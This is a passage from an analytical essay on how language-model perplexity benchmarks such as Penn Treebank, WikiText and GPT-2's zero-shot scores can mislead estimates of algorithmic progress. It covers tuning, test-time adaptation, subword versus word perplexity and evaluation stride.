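| 2012 | Recurrent network | 6 | 124.7 |
| 2013 | Deep recurrent network | 6 | 107.5 |
| 2014 | Large LSTM | 66 | 78.4 |
| 2015 | Large LSTM with variational dropout | 66 | 73.4 |
| 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 23 | 65.4 |
| 2016 | Recurrent cell found by automated search | 54 | 62.4 |
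| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 24 | 57.3 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM with a mixture of softmaxes | 22 | 54.4 |
| 2018 | Transformer-XL | 24 | 54.5 |

Perplexity on Penn Treebank fell by about 15 per cent a year from the recurrent network of 2012 to the best model of 2017, faster than the 10 per cent that Ho and colleagues estimate for the whole period. It then stopped falling, at least among the models Luo and colleagues list. On WikiText-103, by contrast, perplexity in their table falls from 48.7 in 2016 to 18.3 for a large Transformer-XL, which combines the transformer with recurrence. Penn Treebank has less than a million words of training text, which probably limited what a better or larger model could learn from it.

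The best models from 2016 on were also smaller than the large LSTM of 2014, and all of them used the same training set. The preferred equation of Ho and colleagues counts that set only once, so neither parameters nor data can explain the later models' lower loss, and the equation attributes the improvement to the passage of time.

The AWD-LSTM is a standard three-layer LSTM with a better training procedure. Merity and colleagues trained it for 750 passes through the data, and most of their improvements keep the network from memorising the text over so many passes. The most important one randomly switches off some of the connections that carry the network's summary of the earlier words from one word to the next. Perplexity rose from 57.3 to 68.9 without it, and from 57.3 to 63.7 without averaging the parameters over the last part of training.

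### Retuning the older designs

The highway network and the automatically designed cell both have better recorded scores than the LSTM, which seems to show that architectures were improving. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the designs themselves were responsible. They gave all three the same number of parameters, either 10 or 24 million. An automatic tuner searched for each design's best hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). The tuner used about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM.

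| Design | Published score, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Penn Treebank | Retuned, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Automatically designed cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The retuned scores are for models with 24 million parameters, and the published score for the automatically designed cell is for a model of similar size. In the original papers, that cell's perplexity was 18 per cent lower than the large LSTM's, but after equal tuning it was 2 per cent higher than the LSTM's. All of its apparent advantage, 0.20 nats, so came from how researchers had trained the models. The LSTM also had the lowest perplexity at 10 million parameters, with 59.6 against 62.7 and 63.5 for the other two designs.

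Melis and colleagues cannot rule out that their setup favours the LSTM, but they think it more likely that the highway network's original developers had already tuned it well, leaving less room for improvement. On a third dataset, character-level Wikipedia text, the LSTM and the highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character and the automatically designed cell scored 1.33.

The search for settings explains only part of the LSTM's own improvement from 78.4 to 58.3, or 0.30 nats. Two techniques had also appeared since 2014. One uses the same table of word vectors for input and output, and the other, variational dropout, switches off the same parts of the network's memory at every word of a sequence. Removing the first raised the perplexity to 63.2 (0.08 nats), and removing the second raised it to 64.5 (0.10 nats). If these effects add up, which Melis and colleagues did not test, about 0.11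 nats remain for everything else, including the search, the additional layers and connections that skip layers. The search would then account for at most two-fifths of the improvement.

The retuned LSTM also reached its much lower perplexity with far fewer parameters than the large LSTM of 2014, although published counts for the older model disagree. Melis and colleagues list it at 24 million parameters, while both papers by Merity and his colleagues list it at 66 million. The higher figure must be closer, because the model's two recurrent layers alone contain 36 million by the formula in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*. An error this large also matters to any study that uses parameter counts from published tables.

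### Adapting to the test text

A model can also improve its score after training has ended, by learning from the part of the test text it has already read. The neural cache of Grave and colleagues does this with a memory. At each position it stores the network's internal state together with the word that came next. When a similar state occurs again, the cache raises the probability of the stored word. The final probability is a weighted average:

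p(word) = (1 − λ) × p(word from the network) + λ × p(word from the cache)

This works because words recur within a document. On the Wikipedia page about tigers, "tiger" makes up 2.8 per cent of the words, compared with 0.0037 per cent in Wikipedia as a whole.

Dynamic evaluation updates the network's parameters as it reads the test text. In the version described in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017), the model predicts five words, takes a small training step on them, then predicts the next five. A further term in the update pulls the parameters back towards their original values, so that recent text counts most. Each row of the table below compares one trained model with and without adaptation.

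| Trained model | Adaptation | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Grave and colleagues | Neural cache | 82.3 to 72.1 (−12%) | 99.3 to 68.9 (−31%) |
| AWD-LSTM | Neural cache | 57.3 to 52.8 (−8%) | 65.8 to 52.0 (−21%) |
| LSTM of Krause and colleagues | Dynamic evaluation | 85.6 to 71.7 (−16%) | 103.4 to 59.8 (−42%) |
| AWD-LSTM, retrained by Krause and colleagues | Dynamic evaluation | 57.7 to 51.1 (−11%) | 66.1 to 44.3 (−33%) |

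Ho and colleagues excluded models that use caches but kept those that use dynamic evaluation. They write that adapting to the test text sometimes lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent, which is about right for the better models on Penn Treebank but far too low for WikiText-2. Dynamic evaluation lowers the AWD-LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-2 by as much as 3.8 years of progress would if perplexity fell by 10 per cent a year, the rate they estimate, and it requires no additional training beforehand.

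Part of the cache's gain comes from the unknown-word symbol. Merity and colleagues found that, in WikiText-2's validation articles, the cache reduced the loss on this symbol more than on any word, with a total reduction of about 5,000 nats. This is roughly a tenth of the whole gain. An article full of rare names contains many of these symbols, and the cache raises the symbol's probability as it recurs, even though each occurrence may stand for a different name.

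Adaptation still yields valid probabilities, because the model predicts each word before learning from it. Alex Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) argues that it makes comparisons with compression programs fairer, since those programs have no separate training text. But an adapted score reflects both the trained model and what it learned from the test text. The simple LSTM of Krause and colleagues scored 59.8 on WikiText-2 with adaptation, ahead of the much better trained AWD-LSTM without it.

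If a dataset mixes scores with and without dynamic evaluation, some differences in evaluation will look like differences in training. *genCNN* (2015) avoids this by giving dynamic evaluation its own column. Abstracts are less reliable. The one by Yang and colleagues gives 47.69 for Penn Treebank without mentioning dynamic evaluation, and the model's score without it, 54.44, appears only in the results table. The usual gain from dynamic evaluation also grew over time, so scores that include it would exaggerate progress more in 2017 than in 2012. Graves notes that Mikolov's early version had lowered perplexity only from 124.7 to 123.2.

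### Tuning as progress

Tuning counts as progress in methods if a method is anything that lowers the loss for a given amount of training compute. Researchers could also reuse much of what others learned from tuning, by starting from a published recipe instead of repeating the search. Andonov (2019), in *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling*, writes that every notable recurrent model in the few years after the AWD-LSTM built on its code. Yang and colleagues, for example, followed the AWD-LSTM's training recipe but changed the output layer to a mixture of softmaxes, which combines several probability distributions.

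The settings transfer less well. When Melis and colleagues trained an LSTM on WikiText-2 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, it scored 83.2 with 10 million parameters and 76.3 with 24 million. Tuning on WikiText-2 itself lowered these scores to 69.1 and 65.9, or by 17 and 14 per cent. Each reduction is more than a year of progress at the 10 per cent rate, and anyone who moves to another text has to repeat the tuning to get it.

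Like the usual accounts of compute, the scaling equations include the final training run but not the 1,500 search trials that preceded it. If those trials were included, some of the apparent saving from better methods would turn out to be extra compute used in development. The search compute is hard to reconstruct because few papers report the number of settings tried by hand.

Many of these gains also depend on small datasets. Techniques that limit memorising help most when a model is trained on the same million words hundreds of times, and Melis and colleagues found the smallest differences between designs on the dataset where such techniques mattered least. So I would count the reusable techniques as real progress on Penn Treebank, but I would not assume that they reduced compute by the same proportion for models trained on a very large collection of text once or twice.

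### Reusing one small test set

For years, researchers compared models on the same 82,431 test tokens. They normally chose settings on the validation set and used the test set only for the final score. But papers that set a record were easier to publish, so the field could still have favoured methods that happened to suit this test text.

If that had happened on a large scale, test perplexity would have fallen faster than validation perplexity, but the published scores show no such change. Tang and Lin's five-gram model, a method much older than the competition, has a validation perplexity 4.9 per cent above its test perplexity. The gap is 4.8 per cent for the large LSTM of 2014, 4.7 per cent for the AWD-LSTM and 4.0 per cent for Transformer-XL. This slight narrowing would fit a little overfitting to the validation set, which researchers use for tuning.

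This check can't detect methods that suit *Wall Street Journal* text in general, because both sets come from the same newspaper and were prepared in the same way. WikiText-2 is a better check. Between a 2016 LSTM and the AWD-LSTM, which are similar in size, perplexity fell by 22 per cent on Penn Treebank (73.2 to 57.3) and by 24 per cent on WikiText-2 (87.0 to 65.8). The AWD-LSTM used almost the same settings on both, so its full improvement carried over to a different kind of text.

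Chance variation between training runs also affects the scores slightly. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points, the scores varied by about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. They consider a difference of 1.0 to be reliable. The fall from 78.4 to 54.4 is far larger than that, but some neighbouring results at the end of the record, such as 54.4 and 54.5, differ by less.

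The automatically designed cell is the clearest candidate for overfitting, because the search that produced it selected designs by their performance on Penn Treebank. In the 24-million-parameter comparison, its perplexity was 2 per cent above the LSTM's on Penn Treebank and 6 per cent above it on WikiText-2. Melis and colleagues suggest that the design may have overfitted to Penn Treebank, but say that they would need to test deeper versions to be sure. The highway network's gap to the LSTM grew even more, from 7 per cent to 15 per cent, although people designed it. The cell's wider gap on WikiText-2 is therefore weak evidence that the automated search caused overfitting.

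## The 2019 change from words to word pieces

The best single models on Penn Treebank stopped improving at a perplexity of about 54 in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 a paper reported a perplexity of 38 for one of those models with a different vocabulary. Ho and colleagues use this 30 per cent fall as their example of how much a change of tokenizer can affect perplexity.

By 2019 the best-known pre-trained models predicted word pieces, or subwords, instead of whole words. Two examples from 2018 are GPT, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-2, and BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. GPT's vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single entries and rare words consist of several pieces. BERT's vocabulary comes from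 a similar method called WordPiece.

### An old LSTM with a new vocabulary

In *Language Models with Transformers* (2019), Wang, Li and Smola mainly wanted to adapt BERT and GPT to ordinary language modelling by adding LSTM layers. For comparison, they also retrained Yang and colleagues' model, an AWD-LSTM with a mixture of softmaxes, once with BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and once with GPT's of about 40,000. The table gives the test perplexities, with the change from the original word-level model in brackets.

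| Vocabulary | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words (original) | 54.44 | 61.45 |
| BERT's word pieces | 38.04 (−30%) | 42.25 (−31%) |
| GPT's word pieces | 44.92 (−17%) | 49.77 (−19%) |

The paper states that the two new versions beat the original on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 "by 17.8 and 10.6 perplexity points respectively". Each figure is one version's average gain over both benchmarks, though it is easy to misread them as one figure for each benchmark. The version with BERT's vocabulary improved by an average of 17.8 points (16.4 and 19.2), and the version with GPT's by 10.6 (9.5 and 11.7).

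These gains would be extraordinary if they meant better prediction. Work on recurrent networks had lowered the best Penn Treebank perplexity by 26 per cent from 2015 to 2017, and changing the vocabulary lowered perplexity by more than that in one step.

The more likely explanation is that the new scores are averages over word pieces. Wang and colleagues describe their measure as the perplexity of a sub-word language model and mention no conversion to words. They decline to compare their results with Transformer-XL because it predicts words, and they note in a footnote that sub-word and word-level perplexities are not comparable. By that rule, the comparisons behind the gains of 17.8 and 10.6 points are not valid either, yet they present these gains as improvements. The scoring script in the paper's public code would show which unit they used, but the text already makes word pieces very likely.

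### The break-even

A perplexity per piece and a perplexity per word describe equally good predictions when the average number of pieces per word equals the ratio of their logarithms. For BERT's vocabulary on Penn Treebank this break-even is

ln 54.44 / ln 38.04 = 3.997 / 3.639 = 1.10

The threshold is also 1.10 pieces per word on WikiText-2, and for GPT's vocabulary it is 1.05 on both benchmarks. If the tokenizer produced more pieces per word than the threshold, the new model predicted the text worse than the old one. The next table converts the published scores to per-word scores for several possible ratios of pieces to words.

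| Pieces per word | BERT's, Penn Treebank | BERT's, WikiText-2 | GPT's, Penn Treebank | GPT's, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 38.0 | 42.3 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| 1.05 | 45.6 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 60.5 |
| 1.10 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 73.6 |
| 1.15 | 65.7 | 74.1 | 79.5 | 89.4 |
| 1.20 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 96.1 | 108.7 |

The break-even depends slightly on which score represents the original. Yang and colleagues reached 55.97 and 63.33 before a second round of training, called fine-tuning, and 54.44 and 61.45 after it. Wang and colleagues describe 50 passes through the data and no second round. Against the scores from before fine-tuning, the break-even for BERT's vocabulary is 1.11 on both benchmarks.

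The paper does not give the number of pieces. The closest published count is from Subramanian and colleagues, who used BPE to split the WikiText-103 test set into about 261,000 pieces. The set has 245,569 words, so this is 1.06 pieces per word. But they built their vocabulary from WikiText-103's own training text, and a vocabulary built from other text usually needs more pieces.

Ratios for ordinary prose are higher. On PG-19, a benchmark of old books, *ChapterBreak* (2022) gives 1.30 pieces per word for GPT-2's tokenizer and 1.22 for the tokenizer of BigBird, a transformer for long documents. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* reports 1.70 for Llama 2's tokenizer. These figures cannot be applied directly to WikiText. The Llama count treats everything between two spaces as one word, so a comma is part of the word before it, whereas WikiText treats the comma as a separate word.

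The unknown-word symbol could determine whether the ratio of pieces to words reaches the break-even. In the benchmark files, the symbol consists of the letters "unk" between angle brackets. BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from letters, so it would cut the symbol into at least three pieces without a special exception, and the paper mentions none. The symbol makes up 4.8 per cent of Penn Treebank, so two additional pieces each time would add 0.096 pieces per word. That almost reaches the break-even even if the tokenizer splits no real words. The additional pieces would also be very easy to predict, because the rest of the symbol is almost certain after the opening bracket. If the symbol instead had its own vocabulary entry, it would add nothing to the ratio.

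Google also released BERT vocabularies with and without capital letters, and the paper doesn't specify which one was used. Penn Treebank is already in lower case, but the version without capitals would have made WikiText-2 easier to predict, and no ratio could then give an exact conversion.

The difference between validation and test scores is also odd. The original model's validation perplexity is 4 per cent above its test perplexity on both benchmarks. With BERT's vocabulary the gap is 14 per cent on Penn Treebank and 15 per cent on WikiText-2. Changing the vocabulary should not have such different effects on two samples of the same kind of text, and the paper does not explain the difference. On the validation sets the new vocabulary lowers perplexity by only 23 and 24 per cent, and the break-even falls to 1.07. Something about the test evaluation other than the vocabulary may therefore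 have contributed to the 30 per cent reduction in test perplexity.

### "An otherwise unchanged architecture"

Ho and colleagues write that a sub-word vocabulary can lower perplexity by about 30 per cent "in an otherwise unchanged architecture". This is accurate for the published score, but the published figures do not show whether the LSTM became better or worse at predicting the same text.

The architecture also changed a little. Yang and colleagues represented each word on Penn Treebank by 280 numbers, and their model had 22 million parameters. If Wang and colleagues kept that size, going from 10,000 to 30,000 vocabulary entries added 5.6 million parameters, or about a quarter. Copying the dataset sizes from Wang and colleagues' paper would introduce a larger error, because the paper lists 100 million training tokens for Penn Treebank and 200 million for WikiText-2, about 100 times the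 true numbers.

Switching from words to word pieces lowers perplexity by a smaller percentage when the model's perplexity is lower, and by a larger one when there are more pieces per word. With 1.10 pieces per word, a word-level perplexity of 54.4 becomes 37.9 per piece, a reduction of 30 per cent, while a perplexity of 20 becomes 15.2, a reduction of 24 per cent. With 1.30 pieces per word, 20 becomes 10.0, a reduction of 50 per cent.

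Ho and colleagues exclude models designed by automated search, so their analysis should not include the new architectures that Wang and colleagues found through such a search. But this rule would not exclude the two LSTMs with new vocabularies.

### How papers report subword scores

Converting scores from per piece to per word was already established practice. Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, multiplied the probabilities of a word's pieces and reported all their results per word. Subramanian and colleagues also converted their WikiText-103 scores, but they left the scores on two other datasets per piece because every model compared there used the same tokenizer. On WikiText-103, Subramanian and colleagues' standard 16-layer transformer had a perplexity of 25.9 per word. With 1.06 pieces per word, the same predictions would have given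 about 21.4 per piece.

Some conversions are approximate. *ChapterBreak* scores passages of 128 tokens and converts the results with the average ratios for PG-19 given above. A passage full of unusual names has more pieces per word than average, so the fixed ratio makes its word-level perplexity too low.

Using word pieces in both models is not enough to make a comparison fair. Wang and colleagues call the comparison of their largest model with GPT-2 fair because both use sub-word vocabularies, but the two models have different tokenizers. Their model has 395 million parameters and a perplexity of 31.34 on Penn Treebank, against 35.76 for a GPT-2 with 1,542 million parameters. If GPT-2's figure is an average per word, an average of 1.04 pieces per word in the smaller model would be enough to cancel its lead.

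*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) argues that even converted scores are comparable only between models with the same tokenizer and vocabulary. A different vocabulary can change the total loss, and a reader may credit that change to the new architecture. Requiring the same tokenizer and vocabulary makes sense when testing an architecture. But a better tokenizer is itself an improvement in methods, so a study of overall progress should convert the scores to a common unit and count whatever difference remains.

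### What word pieces really add

Word pieces have two advantages over whole words. Related words can share pieces, so what a model learns about "walk" also helps with "walking". A model can also spell out words missing from its vocabulary. The second advantage makes little difference on Penn Treebank or WikiText-2, where the unknown-word symbol replaces such words.

Baevski and Auli compared words and word pieces in the same transformer on WikiText-103, using the same number of training updates, and reported all scores per word. "Tied" models use one table of vectors for both input and output. The adaptive model gives frequent words longer vectors than rare ones.

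| Units and output layer | Test perplexity per word | Parameters (millions) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 24.92 | 477 | 57 |
| Word pieces | 24.25 | 270 | 30 |
| Words, tied | 23.38 | 340 | 56 |
| Word pieces, tied | 23.45 | 236 | 30 |
| Words, adaptive and tied | 20.51 | 247 | 30 |

Word pieces lowered perplexity by 2.7 per cent without tying and raised it by 0.3 per cent with tying. Their clearer advantage was in speed and size, but the adaptive word model was about as fast and as small, and it predicted much better. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because the ordinary word models had shorter vectors than the word-piece models. The ordinary word models also needed so much memory that they were trained on smaller portions of text at a time, which probably lengthened training but did not reduce the number of updates. Baevski and Auli also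 found that the word-piece models did poorly on rare words, whose probability is a product of several predictions.

Averaging over pieces instead of words would have reversed the ranking. At the ratio of 1.06 pieces per word from Subramanian and colleagues, who used almost the same vocabulary, the tied word-piece model would have scored about 19.5, ahead of the adaptive word model's 20.51.

The 30 per cent in the LSTM experiment is thus about ten times the largest gain that Baevski and Auli measured in a common unit. Word pieces might help more on Penn Treebank, which has less than a hundredth of WikiText-103's training text and so fewer examples of each word. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* suggests that how words are split matters a great deal on small datasets. It trained models on the New Testament alone and scored them all per character. In English, perplexity was 2.81 with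 500-entry BPE, 2.59 with 5,000-entry BPE, 2.56 with characters and 2.40 with a tool that looks for meaningful word parts. The worst method's loss was 18 per cent higher than the best's. However, none of the four methods predicts whole words, so the comparison does not measure the gain from switching away from whole words.

Perplexity may also understate the benefit of word pieces. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) reports, as a preliminary finding, that GPT-2 models trained on whole words reached good perplexities but did much worse on tests of grammar than those trained on word pieces.

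Recent experiments control the conditions better, although they no longer include word-level models. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenizers that differ in one setting, and keeps the architecture, training procedure, mixture of training data and number of training tokens the same. Building the tokenizer on English text alone made the largest difference, about 0.03 bits per byte averaged over 31 languages. At One Billion Word's 5.17 bytes per word, that would change word-level perplexity by about 12 per cent. So even a tokenizer badly suited to most of the languages had an effect less than half the size of the 30 per cent fall. However, the models were not all trained on the same amount of text, because a fixed number of tokens covers more bytes when the tokens are longer.

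In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) investigated why subword tokenization helps. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on bytes, added one effect of subword tokenization at a time, and measured the result in bits per byte on the same validation text.

Two effects helped most. The first was processing more text for the same compute. The researchers trained the model on four bytes per step for the first 50,000 steps and then returned it to single bytes. It soon overtook the ordinary byte model and stayed ahead. The second was having information about where subwords begin and end. Marking the ends gave the larger immediate gain, but partly because an end mark gives information about the next byte, such as that a space may follow. Marking the beginnings gives no such hint, and a model that had these marks only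 during training still had an advantage when tested without them.

The other effects were small or negative. Adding about 70 million parameters to the input table, roughly what a 35,000-entry vocabulary would need, helped only a little. Averaging the training loss over subwords instead of bytes made almost no difference, and training the model to predict a whole subword at once made it worse. Gigant and colleagues present these results mainly as training curves and caution that the effects may differ at other scales.

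*Byte Language Models* had earlier found that subword models had lower loss than byte models at equal compute but higher loss at equal size, which fits the advantage from reading more text. A subword tokenizer therefore saves training compute, but a fall in perplexity per piece doesn't show how much.

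## GPT-2's scores on test sets it was not trained for

GPT-2 also predicts word pieces, but its published perplexities on Penn Treebank and WikiText are averages per word. These scores have a different problem because the evaluation was zero-shot, meaning that OpenAI did not train the model on either benchmark. GPT-2 had therefore not learned to predict text that researchers had altered for word-level models.

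### Dividing by the benchmark's words

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained four versions of GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked to by Reddit users, excluding Wikipedia. The tokenizer builds its 50,257 entries from bytes, so the models can assign a probability to any text. To score a benchmark, the researchers divided the total log probability of the test text by the number of units that earlier papers had used. On Penn Treebank and WikiText the unit is the word, however many tokens the model splits it into. The table compares the results with the best earlier scores, which come from models trained on each benchmark.

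| Test set | Best earlier score | GPT-2, 117M parameters | 345M | 762M | 1,542M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

The largest GPT-2 model lowered the best earlier perplexity by 53 per cent on WikiText-2, 23 per cent on Penn Treebank and 4 per cent on WikiText-103. The gains were largest on WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, which have little training text of their own. On One Billion Word, its perplexity was almost twice the earlier best. Radford and colleagues attribute this poor result to the benchmark's large training set and to its shuffled sentences, which leave the model no earlier text to draw on.

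Two of the earlier scores also benefited from dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps training on the test text as it is scored. Papers with Code, a public table of results, lists the 39.14 on WikiText-2 as using this method. The 46.54 on Penn Treebank comes from the same 2018 paper and almost certainly used it too, because the best single models without it scored about 54. Compared with Yang and colleagues' scores without adaptation (54.44 on Penn Treebank and 61.45 on WikiText-2), GPT-2's perplexity was 34 per cent lower on Penn Treebank and 70 per cent lower on WikiText-2.

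### Undoing the formatting

Benchmark text for word-level models has spaces around punctuation marks and splits contractions, so "didn't" becomes "did n't". A model trained on the benchmark learns these conventions, but they are rare in web pages, so a model trained on web pages gives them low probabilities. Radford and colleagues therefore converted the test text back towards ordinary English before scoring it, using rules they call invertible de-tokenizers.

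The rules that convert benchmark text into ordinary text must be reversible for the score to be valid. If every benchmark text converts to a different ordinary text, the probability of the ordinary text can be used as the probability of the original, and the probabilities of all possible originals add up to no more than 1. This fails if a rule turns two originals into the same text, because the model no longer has to predict which one it was. For example, deleting every unknown-word symbol would lower the total loss without improving the model's predictions.

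The divisor must also remain the number of words in the original text. In the earlier example, a passage of 1,000 words had 1,300 tokens and a total loss of 3,900 nats. Suppose the rules remove 150 tokens with a loss of 1 nat each. The total loss falls to 3,750 nats, and perplexity per word improves from 49.4 to 42.5. But perplexity per token worsens from 20.1 to 26.1, because the removed tokens were easier to predict than average.

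This may explain a puzzling result from a later attempt to reproduce the scores. *Adding GPT2 model evaluation on WikiText-103 with optional preprocessing in dev/model-eval/* (joeshmoe0112358, 2024), posted on GitHub, reported perplexities for all four models on WikiText's validation articles. Extensive cleaning of the text raised them by 10 to 14 per cent, as expected if the calculation averaged over GPT-2's tokens. The project's maintainers then called WikiText-103 "a total mess" and switched to other benchmarks.

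It is not entirely clear how much the rules helped. Ho and colleagues cite the GPT-2 paper for an improvement of about 10 per cent on WikiText-103, but the paper gives only a range of 2.5 to 5 perplexity points and doesn't name a benchmark. For a final score of 17.48, that range would mean a reduction of 13 to 22 per cent.

The GitHub discussion contains a second set of scores, which joeshmoe0112358 attributes to Alec Radford. These scores are apparently for the benchmark text without the reversible rules.

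| Parameters (millions) | WikiText-2, paper | WikiText-2, second set | WikiText-103, paper | WikiText-103, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 29.41 | 34.63 | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| 345 | 22.76 | 25.63 | 26.37 | 26.37 |
| 762 | 19.93 | 21.85 | 22.05 | 22.05 |
| 1,542 | 18.34 | 20.40 | 17.48 | 20.04 |

If the second set is genuine, the rules lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 by 9 to 15 per cent (1.9 to 5.2 points), close to the range in the paper. The largest model's score on WikiText-103 fell by 13 per cent. The 2024 study's figure of 10 per cent would then be about right, though slightly low.

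The three identical pairs on WikiText-103 are suspicious. Perhaps the paper applied the rules only to the largest model. The published scores fit this explanation, because going from 762 to 1,542 million parameters lowered perplexity by 21 per cent on WikiText-103 but by only 5 to 11 per cent on the other three test sets in the first table. If the largest model's score were 20.04 instead of 17.48, the fall on WikiText-103 would be 9 per cent. If the rules were applied only to that model, the published scores of the three smaller models are too high relative to its score, and the record on WikiText-103 depends on the rules, since 20.04 would not have beaten 18.3.

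### Lower case and unknown words

Reversible rules can rejoin a contraction, but they can't restore the capitals, punctuation and numbers removed from Penn Treebank. Nor can they recover the 4.8 per cent of its words that were replaced with unknown-word symbols. Each of these changes worsens GPT-2's score more than that of a model trained on the benchmark.

Removing punctuation from a test set raises GPT-2's perplexity because the model still assigns probability to the commas and full stops that often follow words in ordinary English. If it gives punctuation a probability of 10 per cent at every position, the probabilities of the actual words are 10 per cent lower than they could be. This adds 0.105 nats per word and raises perplexity by 11 per cent. Lower-casing has a similar effect, since web pages rarely contain names in forms such as "london".

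Radford and colleagues found the unknown-word symbol only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training data, or once in 300 million words at about five bytes per word. A model that predicted the symbol from this frequency alone would have a loss of 19.5 nats on each occurrence, compared with 3.0 nats for a model that had learned its frequency in Penn Treebank. Because the symbol makes up 4.8 per cent of the words in Penn Treebank, the difference would multiply perplexity by 2.2.

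The real penalty must be much smaller, because GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 tokens at once and a passage of that length contains dozens of these symbols. After the first few, the model can predict more of them from the preceding text. If GPT-2's average loss on each symbol were still 2 nats higher than a trained model's, its perplexity would be about 10 per cent higher. A user warns in a model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that the tokenizer also splits the symbol into three tokens unless the evaluator replaces it first.

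WikiText keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and reversible rules can undo most of its remaining oddities. Models trained on the benchmarks did slightly better on Penn Treebank, where the AWD-LSTM scored 57.3, compared with 65.8 on WikiText-2. The largest GPT-2 did better on WikiText-2, scoring 18.34 there and 35.76 on Penn Treebank. Penn Treebank's lack of capitals and punctuation probably explains part of this reversal, although WikiText's long articles also suit a model that can use a lot of preceding text.

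Unknown words probably explain little of it. They are rarer in WikiText-2 as a whole than in Penn Treebank (2.6 against 4.8 per cent), but they make up 5.3 per cent of WikiText-2's validation articles and probably a similar share of its test articles. Replacing rare words with unknown-word symbols can even lower GPT-2's perplexity. WikiText-103 has the same test articles as WikiText-2 but keeps most of the rare words. In the second set of scores, the smallest GPT-2's perplexity is 8 per cent lower on WikiText-2's version (34.63 against 37.50), but the largest's is 2 per cent higher (20.40 against 20.04). Removing rare words helps a small model more because it predicts them badly. joeshmoe0112358 overlooks the different vocabularies in arguing that the WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 scores should be identical because the test articles are.

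GPT-2's zero-shot score on Penn Treebank makes it look worse than it is when compared with models trained on the same unusual text. In a dataset that mixes the two kinds of score, this would make progress appear slower from 2019 on, whereas averaging over word pieces would make it appear faster.

### Stride

A transformer can read only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit is called its context length, and GPT-2's is 1,024. A test set is far longer, so the evaluator moves a window of 1,024 tokens along the text. The distance the window moves at each step is called the stride.

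The quickest method uses a stride of 1,024, so the windows do not overlap:

1. The model reads tokens 1 to 1,024, and the evaluator adds up the losses on all of them.
2. The model reads tokens 1,025 to 2,048 with no access to the first window.
3. This continues to the end of the text.

Token 1,025 then has no preceding text at all, even though the test set contains 1,024 tokens before it. With a stride of 512, the second window covers tokens 513 to 1,536. The evaluator counts only the losses on tokens 1,025 to 1,536 and uses the first half of the window purely as context, so each counted token has at least 512 tokens before it. For a window of k tokens and a stride of s, the average amount of preceding text after the first window is

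k − (s + 1)/2

Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page, measures the effect with the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 on an unaltered version of WikiText-2.

| Stride | Preceding tokens, range | Average | Computation needed | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 to 1,023 | 511.5 | 1× | 19.44 |
| 512 | 512 to 1,023 | 767.5 | about 2× | 16.44 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | about 1,024× | not measured |

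Halving the stride lowered the same model's perplexity by 15 per cent, or 0.168 nats per token. An earlier version of Hugging Face's page gives almost the same result, with perplexity falling from 19.64 to 16.53.

These two scores also suggest that the loss is higher for tokens with less text before them. With a stride of 1,024, half of the tokens have fewer than 512 tokens before them in the window. With a stride of 512, nearly all have at least that many. If both halves of the windows contain equally difficult text, the average loss must be 3.13 nats in the first half and 2.80 in the second, which correspond to perplexities of 23.0 and 16.4.

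Ho and colleagues cite the same page for their estimate that a longer stride raises perplexity by only about 10 per cent "at realistic settings". But increasing the stride from 512 to 1,024 raises it by 18 per cent, or 1.6 years of progress at their rate of 10 per cent a year. They suggest that evaluators chose longer strides for larger models to save computation. If so, later models look worse than they are, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

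The effect shrinks as context lengths grow. If a model reads 8,192 tokens at a time in non-overlapping windows, only 6 per cent of the tokens have fewer than 512 tokens before them. If the loss on each of those tokens is 0.335 nats higher, as in the GPT-2 example, perplexity rises by about 2 per cent. Two papers that both use non-overlapping windows may therefore seem to follow the same procedure, even though the windows raise perplexity much more in the paper with the shorter context length.

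### A match that is probably a coincidence

Hugging Face's score of 19.44 is an average over GPT-2's tokens, while the 19.93 in the GPT-2 paper is an average over words, so the two aren't comparable, although Hugging Face describes them as "about the same". Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a tutorial, calls the Hugging Face score wrong for this reason, but 19.44 is a valid score per token.

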